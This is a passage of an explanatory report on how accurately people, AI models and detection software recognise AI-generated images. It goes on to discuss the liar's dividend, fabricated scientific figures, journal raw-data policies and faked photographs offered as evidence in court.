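*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a very different result. Its 1,664 participants, aged 20 to 69, correctly judged whether portraits were real or generated 85.2% of the time on average. The study took 70 portraits from FFHQ, a public set of face photographs from Flickr, and had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 recreate each one. The generator wrote a prompt to match the photograph as closely as possible, then made a picture from that prompt. Participants practised on four portraits and were told the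 answers, then judged 20 more without feedback, half of them real. According to a follow-up, *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people had judged 84.7% of the generated portraits and 85.7% of the real ones correctly.

Who took part probably explains little of the difference. Pavão recruited players through personal networks, social media and professional contacts, so they probably knew more about AI than most people, which should have raised their score. Kim and Kim also recruited through online communities and social media.

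The choice of pictures explains more. Pavão wanted hard cases and kept only the best of several attempts, while Kim and Kim describe no such selection. The generators also differed, which can matter a good deal. In the portrait test, people caught 88.9% of the Imagen 3 faces but only 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o ones, although the researchers made both sets in July 2025 from the same photographs.

The real photographs also differed between the two tests. Pavão's players rejected 44% of the real ones they saw, three times the share in Kim and Kim's test. One of Pavão's captions describes a woman on a runway in a striking red and black dress, and professional pictures of that kind may look as polished as a generated image. A Flickr portrait is more likely to look like a snapshot.

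Pavão defends the hand-picking by pointing out that people who share a generated portrait also choose their most realistic attempt. That fairly describes anyone who sets out to deceive, so 54% is probably the better guide to careful fakes and 85% to casual ones. Neither figure applies to someone scrolling through a news feed, because participants in both tests were told to look for fakes.

Many AI-generated images in circulation are easier to recognise than either set of pictures. Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, who studies online misinformation at the University of California, Davis, and her co-authors analysed more than 28,000 AI-generated images from Instagram. According to UC Davis, even the most photorealistic images departed from reality in their physical details, their subjects' behaviour or their setting. But a collection of known AI images may leave out those that everybody took for photographs.

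Researchers at Northwestern University showed people 149 real photographs and 450 images generated by tools including Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of the university's business school, reports that people judged 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs correctly, and that simple portraits were harder to judge than group photographs. Group photographs contain more hands and faces that a generator can get wrong.

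In Microsoft's online game "Real or Not", more than 12,500 people made some 287,000 judgements and did only modestly better than chance (Elmas, 2026, *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*). The technology news site TechSpot reports that the most convincing fakes came from an older type of generator and either showed a face in profile or inserted an AI-made element into a real photograph. Most of an AI-altered photograph is genuine, so most of what a viewer checks will look right.

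Images from newer generators also seem harder to spot. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that American adults recognise about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% from models released since 2025. Release date alone doesn't determine the difficulty, though. Kim and Kim's participants recognised four in five portraits from ChatGPT-4o's image generator, which also dates from 2025.

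### Age, practice and training

Accuracy in Kim and Kim's study fell steeply with age. People in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and those in their thirties 87.7%, compared with 80.5% for people in their forties, 71.8% for those in their fifties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. Almost four in five participants were under 40, so the overall average mostly reflects younger people's scores. If every age group counted equally, the average would be about 79%.

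Accuracy also fell faster with age on phones, by about 0.6 points a year compared with 0.2 on computers. Small screens may hide details that older viewers need, but participants chose their own device and few older people used a computer. Participants who rated themselves as good at spotting AI scored better, which is a little surprising because Shen and many psychologists warn that people overestimate their own skills.

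When Kim and Kim asked people what they had looked at, most mentioned a painting-like appearance or skin texture. In the recalculation by Kim and colleagues, texture was the only listed visual cue associated with higher accuracy after adjusting for age, sex and device, with a difference of just under four points. People who said they had checked the eyes or looked for garbled text did slightly worse than others.

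Systematic training seems to help more than a list of tips. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes an Australian National University study that trained people to attend to six characteristics of AI-made faces, after which some reached nearly perfect accuracy. Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, reports that the training nearly doubled people's accuracy. Accuracy can only double from 50% or less, so they were probably doing no better than chance before training. This fits earlier research that Kim and Kim cite, in which people took some AI faces for human more often than they did real faces.

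*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts got better at telling generated images from real ones after training. The researchers randomly assigned one group to judge picture set A before the training and set B afterwards, while the other group did the reverse, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of the training. The analysts worked on desktop computers with no time limit.

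How long such training stays useful depends on what people learn from it. Kim and Kim warn that the marks left by earlier generators may not appear in pictures from newer ones. *MIRROR* (2026) gives some reason to be less worried. It tested 50 people, from ordinary users to detection specialists, on a collection of more than 30,000 images from 27 generators, and recorded their confidence and response times. It concluded that ordinary people rely mainly on stable expectations about the real world rather than on the marks of a particular generator. Knowledge of how shadows fall should therefore stay useful longer than knowledge of one generator's errors, such as drawing six fingers.

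### AI models as judges

Kim and colleagues gave 198 of the portraits to 19 AI models that accept both pictures and text. Each model received the four labelled examples that people had practised on, then judged one portrait at a time. The researchers scored the models by balanced accuracy, which gives real and generated portraits equal weight.

In June 2026 the best of 14 models scored 87% at telling AI-generated portraits from real photographs, about level with people in their twenties. Four weeks later, in a test of five new releases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made, so it scored 88.6%. In repeat tests with five other sets of examples, both models averaged about 92%.

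Other models were much more biased toward one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 31.8% of the real photographs as real, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted 98.5% of them but identified only 9.1% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as generated. People showed no such bias at any age. The models were also less consistent than their scores suggest. Over six runs with different examples, the verdict on about one in four portraits changed at least once, although some of that was ordinary variation between runs.

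The models' explanations are a poor guide to whether a verdict is right. They often mentioned overly smooth skin, and verdicts that did so were more accurate than average on generated portraits but 78 points less accurate on real photographs. A model that wrongly calls a photograph AI-made gives much the same explanation as one that correctly identifies a fake. About half of the human participants said they relied on a feeling, but almost none of the models' explanations expressed any doubt.

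The test may overstate how well the models perform. FFHQ is public, and the labelled test portraits had been online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them. The fakes also came from only two generators, both a year old when the test was run.

### Detectors and new generators

Developers build detection software by training a neural network on many pictures labelled as real or generated. The network learns whatever separates the two groups, often a faint pattern in the pixels that no viewer would notice. If a new generator doesn't leave that pattern, the software labels its images as real.

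*Fleet* (2026) tested existing detectors on images from many generators and found that they can fail badly. The generators included ProGAN, which dates from 2017, and Nano Banana Pro, which Ian Weber used for his picture of Maduro. The table gives the percentage of images from four generators that each detector caught, and the percentage of real photographs that it correctly accepted in the Nano Banana Pro test.

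| Detector | ProGAN | Playground v2.5 | OmniGen2 | Nano Banana Pro | Real photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 100.0 | 87.0 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 75.0 |
| CLIPDetection | 98.8 | 75.1 | 72.7 | 56.6 | 75.8 |
| AIDE | 99.5 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 4.5 | 98.6 |
| SAFE | 100.0 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| PLM | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

SAFE and PLM almost never flag a real photograph as generated, and they detect images from three of these generators very well, but they caught almost none from Nano Banana Pro. FreqNet and CLIPDetection caught over half of Nano Banana Pro's images, but they wrongly flag a quarter of all real photographs. A seller could truthfully advertise that SAFE recognises 99.8% of real photographs and every ProGAN image, but a buyer could not judge from those figures how well it detects the images people are making now.

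Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, also found that existing detectors did worse on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 than on older test sets. The test images include some made from scratch, some that recreate a reference picture, and some with a local edit. A method called SAP-DSP did better on them than the existing detectors.

Matthew Groh, who worked on the Northwestern study, told Kellogg Insight that detection software often misses fakes that have been cropped or compressed, as happens to almost every picture on social media. The general AI models in Kim and colleagues' test were not built to detect fakes, so they may depend less on the traces left by a particular generator. But the test used one set of clean portraits, so it doesn't show how well the models handle compressed screenshots.

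### Judging together

Elmas studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people post pictures, videos and audio clips and discuss whether they are real. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a program. Twelve hours after the post goes up, the program publishes a score for how the discussion leaned, and it reveals the answer only after members have discussed the post. Elmas could compare the score with the answer for 285 posts, and the community was right on 72.3% of them. Always answering "real" would have been correct on 58%.

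Members wrongly called 55 of the 166 real items AI-made and missed 24 of the 119 generated ones. Still photographs produced the most false accusations. These numbers are somewhat uncertain because the correct answers depend on the poster's honesty, and people tend to post items they expect to fool others.

Longer discussions were more accurate. The 27 posts with at least four reasoned comments reached 85% accuracy, whereas individual comments were right 66% of the time. About 70% of the comments that gave a reason pointed to something visible or audible, and only 4% traced the item to its source. Yet source-tracing appeared in 21% of the program's summaries of whole discussions. One member who finds the original photograph on a news site can settle the question for everyone else. When a summary mentioned the source, the community had mostly concluded that the item was real.

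Over the year, the odds that the members would call a real item AI-made rose by about 16% a month. They also seem to have caught more of the generated items, so their overall accuracy did not change significantly. But a growing share of their mistakes were about real pictures.

### One generated picture in twenty

These experiments contain a much higher proportion of fakes than most people see. Half of Kim and Kim's portraits were generated. If only one picture in twenty were generated, 1,000 pictures would include 50 generated ones and 950 real ones. A viewer who did as well as their participants would catch 84.7% of the generated pictures, or about 42, and wrongly flag 14.3% of the real ones, or about 136. Only 42 of the 178 pictures she called AI-made, or 24%, would be generated.

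The general rule, with p for the share of pictures that are generated, h for the share of those she catches, and f for the share of real ones she wrongly flags, is

p·h / ( p·h + (1 − p)·f )

If half the pictures were generated, 86% of her accusations would be right. She is equally good at telling real from generated in both cases, but in the first there are 19 real photographs for every fake, so even a small error rate leads her to accuse many real ones. Her judgment is much more reliable when she accepts a picture as real, since only about eight of the 822 she accepts are generated.

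The same sum for three of the AI models, which judged the same portraits, gives very different results.

| Judge | Generated caught (of 50) | Real wrongly flagged (of 950) | Share of flagged pictures that are generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the portrait study | 42 | 136 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 648 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50 | 216 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 14 | 75% |

Fable 5 catches every fake, but four out of five images it flags are real. GPT-5.6 Sol misses six fakes, but three-quarters of the images it flags are fake. A platform that sends doubtful pictures to human checkers might prefer Fable 5. A teacher about to accuse a pupil would be much better off with GPT-5.6 Sol, but would still be wrong one time in four.

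One in twenty is only an illustration. The share of generated images is close to zero in an old family album and close to 100% on an account that posts only AI images. Test designers often deliberately leave this share unspecified. *WildFakeToolBench* (2026) used the general model GPT-5.6 Luna as a detector and instructed it not to assume any proportion of fakes and to treat both kinds of mistake as equally serious. That is sensible for a fair test, but anyone who then uses such a detector still has to supply the proportion and decide which mistake would be worse.

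### How suspicion costs real photographs

People often respond to news about deepfakes by resolving to be more suspicious. Psychologists use signal detection theory to show what that does. Imagine that every picture gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. For real pictures these impressions spread in a bell curve around a low value, and for generated ones around a higher value. The distance between the two curves, called d′, is the viewer's skill. She answers "AI" whenever the impression passes her threshold, c. Both can be worked out from her results:

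d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ · ( z(h) + z(f) )

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The average rates in the portrait study give a d′ of about 2.1 and a threshold very near zero, so people favored neither answer.

Suppose the viewer reads an alarming article and lowers her threshold until she catches 95% of generated pictures. Her skill is unchanged, so d′ stays at 2.1 and f rises from 14.3% to about 33%. Among the same 1,000 pictures, she catches five more fakes but wrongly rejects about 175 more real photographs. Only 13% of the pictures she calls fake are generated. Training and closer inspection can raise d′, but deciding to be more suspicious only lowers the threshold.

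When a real photograph is wrongly called AI-generated, the photographer can lose credit and the subject may not be believed, as happened when social media users dismissed the Reuters picture of two weeping women on CBC's site as AI-made. The accusation can also affect whoever uses the picture. In a study of 21 August 2026, the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites, compared AI-generated images with stock photographs at the top of company web pages. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), itself AI-written, reports that the origin of the picture made no difference to trust until a viewer suspected AI, and that trust then dropped even if the picture was real. One participant, who had only been asked about trust in the company, dismissed a photograph of real people as "fake/AI generated".

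If that account is accurate, paying a photographer earns a company no extra trust unless visitors can tell that its pictures are real. Distrust could also cause the suspicion, since someone who already dislikes a web page may be quicker to judge its pictures fake.

Shen is more concerned with the effort that doubt requires. She told UC Davis that in the past, believing what one saw "allowed us to conserve our cognitive resources". Someone who is sceptical by default has to examine every picture, and on the figures above, 136 of the 178 pictures that look suspicious will be real. She compares misinformation to pollution of a reservoir, where a handful of people can spoil a resource that everyone uses. Teaching users to be wary leaves the work to them, while the platforms may earn money from the attention that false pictures attract. She still teaches media literacy, but she thinks it is not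 enough and wants platforms and governments to act as well.

People doubted images before image generators existed. In 2018 UC Davis reported an online experiment by Shen and colleagues in which 3,476 people rated the credibility of fake images. Most rated them low, even when the researchers attributed the images to *The New York Times* or the American broadcaster NPR. Ratings of fakes alone cannot show whether people recognized the fakes or doubted images in general. The result does suggest that a respected source adds less to an image's credibility than one might expect.

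### The liar's dividend

Widespread doubt also helps people with something to hide, because they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In 2017 the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by talking of "fake photos". According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's past remarks about self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes.

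In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether American politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of four such scandals, followed by a response the researchers had written for the politician. Some responses called the story fake news or a deepfake, and either stressed how hard it has become to know what is true or blamed political opponents and urged supporters to rally round. The researchers compared these with an apology, a plain denial and silence.

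When people read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among members of both parties. They worked better than silence or an apology and at least as well as a plain denial. When people watched a video, the claims mostly failed, although blaming opponents helped in one of the two video studies. In a further experiment, fact-checking could cancel the gain in support.

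The researchers expected such claims to work by making people doubt the story, but the evidence on that was mixed. Support could rise without a matching fall in belief in the story, perhaps because the claim gives supporters a reason to stand by someone they already like. The researchers also expected trust in the media to fall, but it generally did not.

This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that false claims of "deepfake" are destroying trust, but it has two limits here. The experiments used written reports and video, so they do not show how the claim works against a still photograph, which is easier to fake than a video and gives viewers less to check. They also appeared in February 2024, before the most convincing current generators existed, when participants who had rarely seen a good fake had little reason to doubt a video.

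Elmas, however, cites Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020) for the view that deepfakes weaken trust in authentic media even among people who recognise the fakes. That concerns the effect of seeing a fake, while Schiff and colleagues measured the effect of hearing a politician allege one, so both findings can be true. Neither tracks trust over the years. Suspicion has risen over time on r/RealOrAI, but only among people who joined the forum to hunt for fakes. The experiments show that suspicion harms genuine pictures when it arises, but not whether the general public now trusts genuine photographs less than it did.

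### Recordings as a check on what people say

Most of what anyone knows comes from the word of others, and Regina Rini argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings help keep people honest. A recording can correct a false claim, as when a minister denies making a remark and a tape shows that he made it. Recordings also work when nobody plays them, because people who know that one may exist are more careful about what they claim. Rini calls this a backstop. Her concern is that if anyone can dismiss a recording as a deepfake, the minister has less to fear from the tape, and ordinary testimony becomes less reliable even in cases that never involved a recording.

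Joshua Habgood-Coote replied in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023) that the more catastrophic predictions are exaggerated. In his view, people came to trust recordings not only because of the technology but because others followed social norms about how to make, edit and present them, and those norms can survive a new way of faking. He also points out that public trust in photographs has survived a long history of manipulation. He doesn't deny that deepfakes cause harm, but he thinks the harm is part of wider social problems with how people share knowledge, and that proposed solutions have relied too much on technical fixes.

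The two disagree mainly about what trust in recordings depended on. If it depended on recordings being hard to fake, generators that make faking easy remove the basis for it. If it depended on the conduct of photographers, editors and archivists, that basis remains wherever they keep to their rules. The history of photographic fakery only partly supports Habgood-Coote, because darkroom manipulation took skill and time and a generator needs neither. Most false claims that a real video is a deepfake have failed, which also supports him, within the limits already mentioned.

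The Reddit discussions offer some support to both Rini and Habgood-Coote. Members who judged by appearance grew more likely to reject real pictures, which is the loss of confidence that Rini fears. Members who found the source could still settle whether a picture was real, and the source was usually a person or organisation that had followed the rules Habgood-Coote describes. A bystander's phone picture of a police beating often lacks the known source that an agency photograph has, and it is also the kind of record that powerful people have most reason to call fake.

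## What happens when generated images are offered as evidence in science, courts and insurance?

Journal editors, judges and insurers usually know who gave them a picture, whereas people who see a bystander's photograph online often cannot find out who took it. But the person who submits a picture as evidence tends to benefit if it is believed. A researcher wants a paper accepted, for example, and a customer wants a refund. These institutions still rely on many checks based on the assumption that faking a picture takes some skill, as it once did.

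### Why scientific images are easy to imitate

Almost everyone has seen enough hands and faces to notice when one is wrong. Hardly anyone outside biology and medicine has looked at histology images, which show thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope, so most people have nothing to compare a fake with. Specialists can lack this experience too. In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) point out that when a paper combines several techniques, its reviewers may not be experts in the one that supposedly produced the image.

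Generated images also lack the traces that give away older fakes. A researcher who falsifies a figure by hand usually copies, moves or erases parts of a real one. Mike Rossner, a consultant on image integrity, told Chemistry World that this tends to leave duplicated areas and stray straight lines, and that AI-made images have neither. According to PetaPixel's *Scientists Warns That AI Images May Cause Havoc in Medical Research* (2025), software that finds copied or spliced areas is less effective against pictures made entirely by AI. Hartung and colleagues cite two surveys, of 20,621 and 960 articles, in which 3.8% and 6.1% contained improperly reused or duplicated images. Investigators could count those cases because the repetition was visible, but they cannot count generated figures in the same way.

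Quinn Besford of the Leibniz Institute of Polymer Research in Dresden complains that journals and reviewers press for "perfect" images, although a few stray particles do not make a conclusion invalid. This preference makes imitation even easier, because a generator can easily produce a spotless picture and a reviewer who expects one has no reason to be suspicious.

### How well specialists do

Hartung and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to generate microscope images of mouse kidney, each centred on a glomerulus, one of the organ's tiny filters. They used DreamBooth, which trains an existing generator further on a few pictures. They trained one model on 3 genuine images and another on 15, and generated a set of fakes from each. Participants then judged 8 genuine and 8 generated images one at a time.

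Of the 1,021 German university students recruited for the study, 816 finished. The 526 who had worked with tissue images before judged images correctly 69.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the 290 who had not. Only ten students, all of them experienced, judged every image correctly. Both groups found fakes from a model trained on 3 images easier to recognise than genuine images, but fakes from a model trained on 15 images harder. Almost any laboratory has 15 images, and a forger could train on far more, generate hundreds and submit the best one.

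The "experts" were undergraduates with an average age of 23, so experienced pathologists would probably have done better. But everyone in the survey knew that some images were fake, and reviewers normally aren't warned. The generator is also old, so the 2024 results probably understate how convincing a current fake would be.

In September 2025 Besford, the doctoral researcher Nadiia Davydiuk and their colleagues published fake electron microscope images of invented materials in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Davydiuk had first made some with ChatGPT, using simple written requests, to show Besford what was possible. The team named the materials after what they resembled, such as "nano-cheetos" for a scatter of twisted tubes. Neither Besford nor Matthew Faria, a co-author in Melbourne, could tell such fakes from real images.

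The team then surveyed 250 scientists. According to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), the Hamburg research cluster of another co-author, each participant saw either a real image or an AI-made version and answered "real", "fake" or "unsure". Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, reports that the experts' accuracy was 40–51% and describes it as no better than chance. Comparing this score with 50% is not quite right, because "unsure" answers may have lowered it. But even at 51% accuracy, about half the answers were not correct.

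A more recent test used fakes that reverse a study's result. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, took 52 authentic images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, in which separated proteins appear as bands and a darker band usually means more protein. Others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. In April 2026 the team uploaded the images to ChatGPT Images 2.0 with requests such as "preserve the background and reverse the protein trend", and kept the successful results, which took an average of 5 to 10 attempts.

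Twenty-four researchers with doctorates, all active peer reviewers with more than five years' experience, judged the images and were right 50.5% of the time. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake, and the same share of the authentic ones, so an image they called fake was no more likely to be altered than any other. Luo and colleagues discarded failed attempts, so the study shows how good the successful fakes are, not how often an attempt succeeds.

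Some medical images are easier to judge. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that radiologists recognised 75% of generated scans and 83.4% of real ones. They did best with X-rays (91%) and ultrasound (88%), and worst with MRI (77%) and CT (70%). Years of experience made no difference. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists tried to pick out one generated picture of vitiligo, a disease that causes patches of skin to lose their colour, from among three real ones. Junior doctors found it more often than senior ones. One picture is too few to prove that experience hurts, but neither study suggests that journals could solve the problem by choosing more senior reviewers.

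### What detectors catch in western blots

Western blots are a natural target for paper mills, companies that sell fabricated manuscripts. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free online detectors on 48 fake blots, made with ChatGPT in May 2024, and 48 real ones from articles published in 2015. The last two columns below give the predictive value, the share of flagged blots that are fake. This share depends on how common fakes are, as in the earlier example where one portrait in twenty was generated.

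| Detector | Fakes caught (of 48) | Real blots wrongly flagged (of 48) | Flagged blots that are fake, if 1 blot in 10 is fake | Flagged blots that are fake, if 1 blot in 200 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 | 22 | 19% | 1.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 9 | 6 | 14% | 0.7% |
| Illuminarty | 34 | 28 | 12% | 0.6% |

An editor who ran the detector Is It AI? on 1,000 blots, five of them fake, would probably catch all five but also wrongly flag about 456 of the 995 real ones.

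Gosselin also cropped the blots from four lanes to two. The detector Is It AI? then missed 20 fakes instead of 2, but wrongly flagged 4 real blots instead of 22. Cropping doesn't change where an image came from, so the verdict must depend partly on the image's size and layout. An author could therefore change the verdict in either direction by preparing the figure differently.

In 2026, Luo and colleagues retested Is It AI? and Illuminarty, along with AI or Not. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real image, where guessing would score 0.5. AI or Not scored 0.79, Is It AI? 0.73 and Illuminarty 0.49. Is It AI? had scored 0.90 in Gosselin's test. The two tests used different generators and partly different kinds of image, so the lower score does not prove that the tool has become less effective, but it gives editors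 no reason to trust the earlier result.

Large publishers, including Springer Nature, Elsevier, Taylor & Francis and the Royal Society of Chemistry, screen figures with more specialised software, either Proofig AI or Imagetwin, according to Chemistry World. When Rossner ran Proofig on the nanomaterials article, it missed the generated pictures. Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, got it to flag one of them, and said the company chooses settings that flag very few genuine images but let some fakes through. Gosselin's results make that choice understandable, but it also means that a clean scan is weak evidence that a figure is genuine.

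### Careless illustrations and invented data

The best-known AI image in a published paper is a drawing of a rat with enormous genitals. It appeared in February 2024 in a review article in *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology*, and some of its labels were nonsense words. The authors had disclosed using Midjourney, and the journal retracted the article within days.

Nobody could have mistaken that drawing for a measurement. Its authors disclosed how they had made it, so it was authentic, but it was not truthful, because rats do not look like that. The authors and reviewers who let it through were at fault. A generated western blot is not authentic, because it is presented as the record of an experiment that nobody did, even if the result it shows later turns out to be correct. Readers can spot an absurd drawing by looking at it, but not a good fake blot.

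Well-documented cases of AI-invented data in published papers are much harder to find. Hartung, Besford, Gosselin and Luo all tested fakes that they or their colleagues had made, so their results show what is possible but not how often it happens. Even if there were many cases, few would come to light, because a successful fake raises no suspicion and a reader who suspects one can rarely prove it without the original files.

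There are still good reasons to expect such cases. Hartung and colleagues cite surveys in which 2–4% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results, and about 15% knew of a colleague who had. Reeves-McLaren notes that about 800 fabricated crystallography papers from one paper mill passed peer review at several major publishers. Image generators now give people who were already willing to cheat a tool that takes less skill than Photoshop.

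### What journals now require

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in August 2026, distinguishes explanatory images from primary research images. Authors may use AI to help make explanatory images, such as flow charts and schematic drawings, if they name the tool and its version in the caption. They may not use AI to create or alter primary research images, such as microscope pictures, western blots, X-rays and photographs of patients, even to adjust brightness or contrast. AI may help draw charts and graphs only if they derive directly from the data by a method that the authors describe and others can repeat. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains on Elsevier's behalf that a conceptual diagram "is not the same as an image that represents research evidence."

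Springer Nature is stricter about illustrations. Its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* generally does not allow generative AI images. Dementia Researcher's *Three tips to avoid AI image mistakes in science* lists exceptions for articles specifically about AI and for tools built on scientific data that others can check and attribute. Springer Nature's August 2026 framework, *Springer Nature journal policies*, sorts uses of AI by risk into green, amber and red, and puts fabricated data and photorealistic images in red. Dementia Researcher also quotes an expert on publishing policy who finds that journals' guidance is rarely specific. Elsevier's guidance has been more specific since August, but one publisher may still accept a schematic drawing that another rejects.

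All these rules work only on people who are willing to follow them. A forger who submits a fabricated figure is already breaking the ban on fabricated data, so the extra ban on AI adds little. Journals could stop forgers by demanding something harder to fake than a figure. Elsevier's policy allows editors to ask for the original, unprocessed images, but it doesn't make everyone submit them. The *Science* journals go further. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that they require authors to share the data and code underlying all research articles, and that *Science* has worked with a company called DataSeer to evaluate whether authors comply.

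### Would depositing raw data help?

A published figure is a small, compressed copy of the raw file that a microscope or scanner produces, and many researchers want journals to collect these raw files. PetaPixel quotes Hartung's view that forgery is much harder when the forger must also supply fabricated files in their original format. The full-quality file also gives forensic software more data to analyze than a compressed figure in a PDF.

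Reeves-McLaren explains in the most detail why raw files are hard to forge. Large facilities such as Diamond Light Source, a British research centre that produces intense X-rays, save measurements in a standard format called NeXus. Each file records the energy of the beam, the settings of the device that selects its wavelength, the calibration of the detector and the time of the measurement. These values depend on one another, so a forger would need to know the state of that machine on that day, which the facility seldom publishes. By contrast, powder diffraction results often reach readers as two columns of numbers. Within minutes, Reeves-McLaren got Google's Gemini to write code for manipulating such data.

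The argument is strong for a large shared facility, which also has its own records of who used the machine, but weaker for an ordinary laboratory. Reeves-McLaren says that the settings in a laboratory instrument's file are not routinely open to manual editing, but one of the example formats, PANalytical's .xrdml, is based on XML, which any text editor can open. An AI system that can write code can also write a plausible file. None of the experiments described here asked people to forge raw files, so how much harder it is remains a matter of informed opinion.

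A genuine raw file can also support a false claim. A researcher can measure one sample and say that it was another, and the file will pass every check on its origin. Raw data cannot show that an experiment would give the same result if repeated, which is why Faria and Besford want journals to publish replication studies alongside prominent papers. Requiring raw files would still prevent the easiest kind of fraud, in which somebody prompts an AI model and pastes the output into a manuscript.

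According to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter, many raw files open only in software that the manufacturer licenses with the instrument, so an editor could be unable to view them. Davydiuk and colleagues propose giving each manuscript a folder, with a subfolder for each figure that holds the instrument's files. Rossner wants universities to keep the originals where nobody can change or delete them, which would also protect honest researchers against later accusations. Hartung and colleagues add that journals should check images before publication, because the originals may be unrecoverable later and other scientists waste money building on a false result. Signed capture, in which the instrument digitally signs each file as it is made, could strengthen these safeguards.

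Luo and colleagues suggest three steps for journals. Authors would submit uncropped originals, such as the whole blot and time-stamped photographs. Staff would check each file's metadata, the embedded information about when and how a device made it, and flag files without any. Reviewers would then look for biological impossibilities, such as a protein of the wrong size or a tumour that grew too fast. Ordinary software often removes metadata when people send or convert a picture, so its absence is a good reason to ask for the original file but a poor reason to suspect the author.

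### Courts

In September 2025 a judge in Alameda County, California, threw out a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted an AI-generated video of a real witness. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) describes it as one of the earliest documented cases of its kind. A judge watching a video can notice an odd voice or a face that barely moves, but a still photograph of something like a cracked phone screen gives far fewer signs of fabrication.

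Tan and colleagues tested whether people could spot fakes of the kinds of pictures submitted in everyday disputes. They collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, including car damage, spoiled food, defective clothes, deliveries and receipts, and left out any that looked professionally staged. GPT-4o described each photograph in detail, including flaws such as poor lighting. Six generators then made one picture from each description, and the researchers used all 1,200 fakes without selecting the best. 136 people without forensic training each judged 20 pictures, half of them fake.

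They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the one in twenty answers that were "unsure". Tan and colleagues also tested four general AI models that accept pictures and three purpose-built detectors. The table shows the percentage of each generator's fakes that they recognised. Gemini 3 Pro Image is another name for Nano Banana Pro.

| Source of the pictures | People | Four AI models (average) | Best of three detectors |
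|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0 | 19.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5 | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4 | 40.3 | 8.0 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 83.1 | 86.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen Image Plus | 93.0 | 97.6 | 14.5 |
| Real photographs correctly accepted | 64.2 | 100 | at least 97.5 |

The AI models never called a real photograph fake, but they accepted most of the good fakes. Their stated confidence was also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. People's confidence was a better guide, since those who chose 7 were right 82% of the time. The quickest fifth of people's answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longer on pictures they found hard to judge.

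People and models tend to fail on different pictures. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes because nobody would plate burnt food that way, while all four models called it real and praised its natural light. No way of combining their judgments would catch every error, because most people and most models were wrong about the same 15.2% of the pictures, and more looking would not have helped.

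A real judge should do better than the people in the experiment, who could not enlarge the images and had no testimony, documents or opposing lawyer to help them. But the ordinary American test for admitting a photograph as evidence is not demanding. The party offering it needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness that the photograph fairly shows the scene is usually sufficient, and that witness can be a dishonest litigant.

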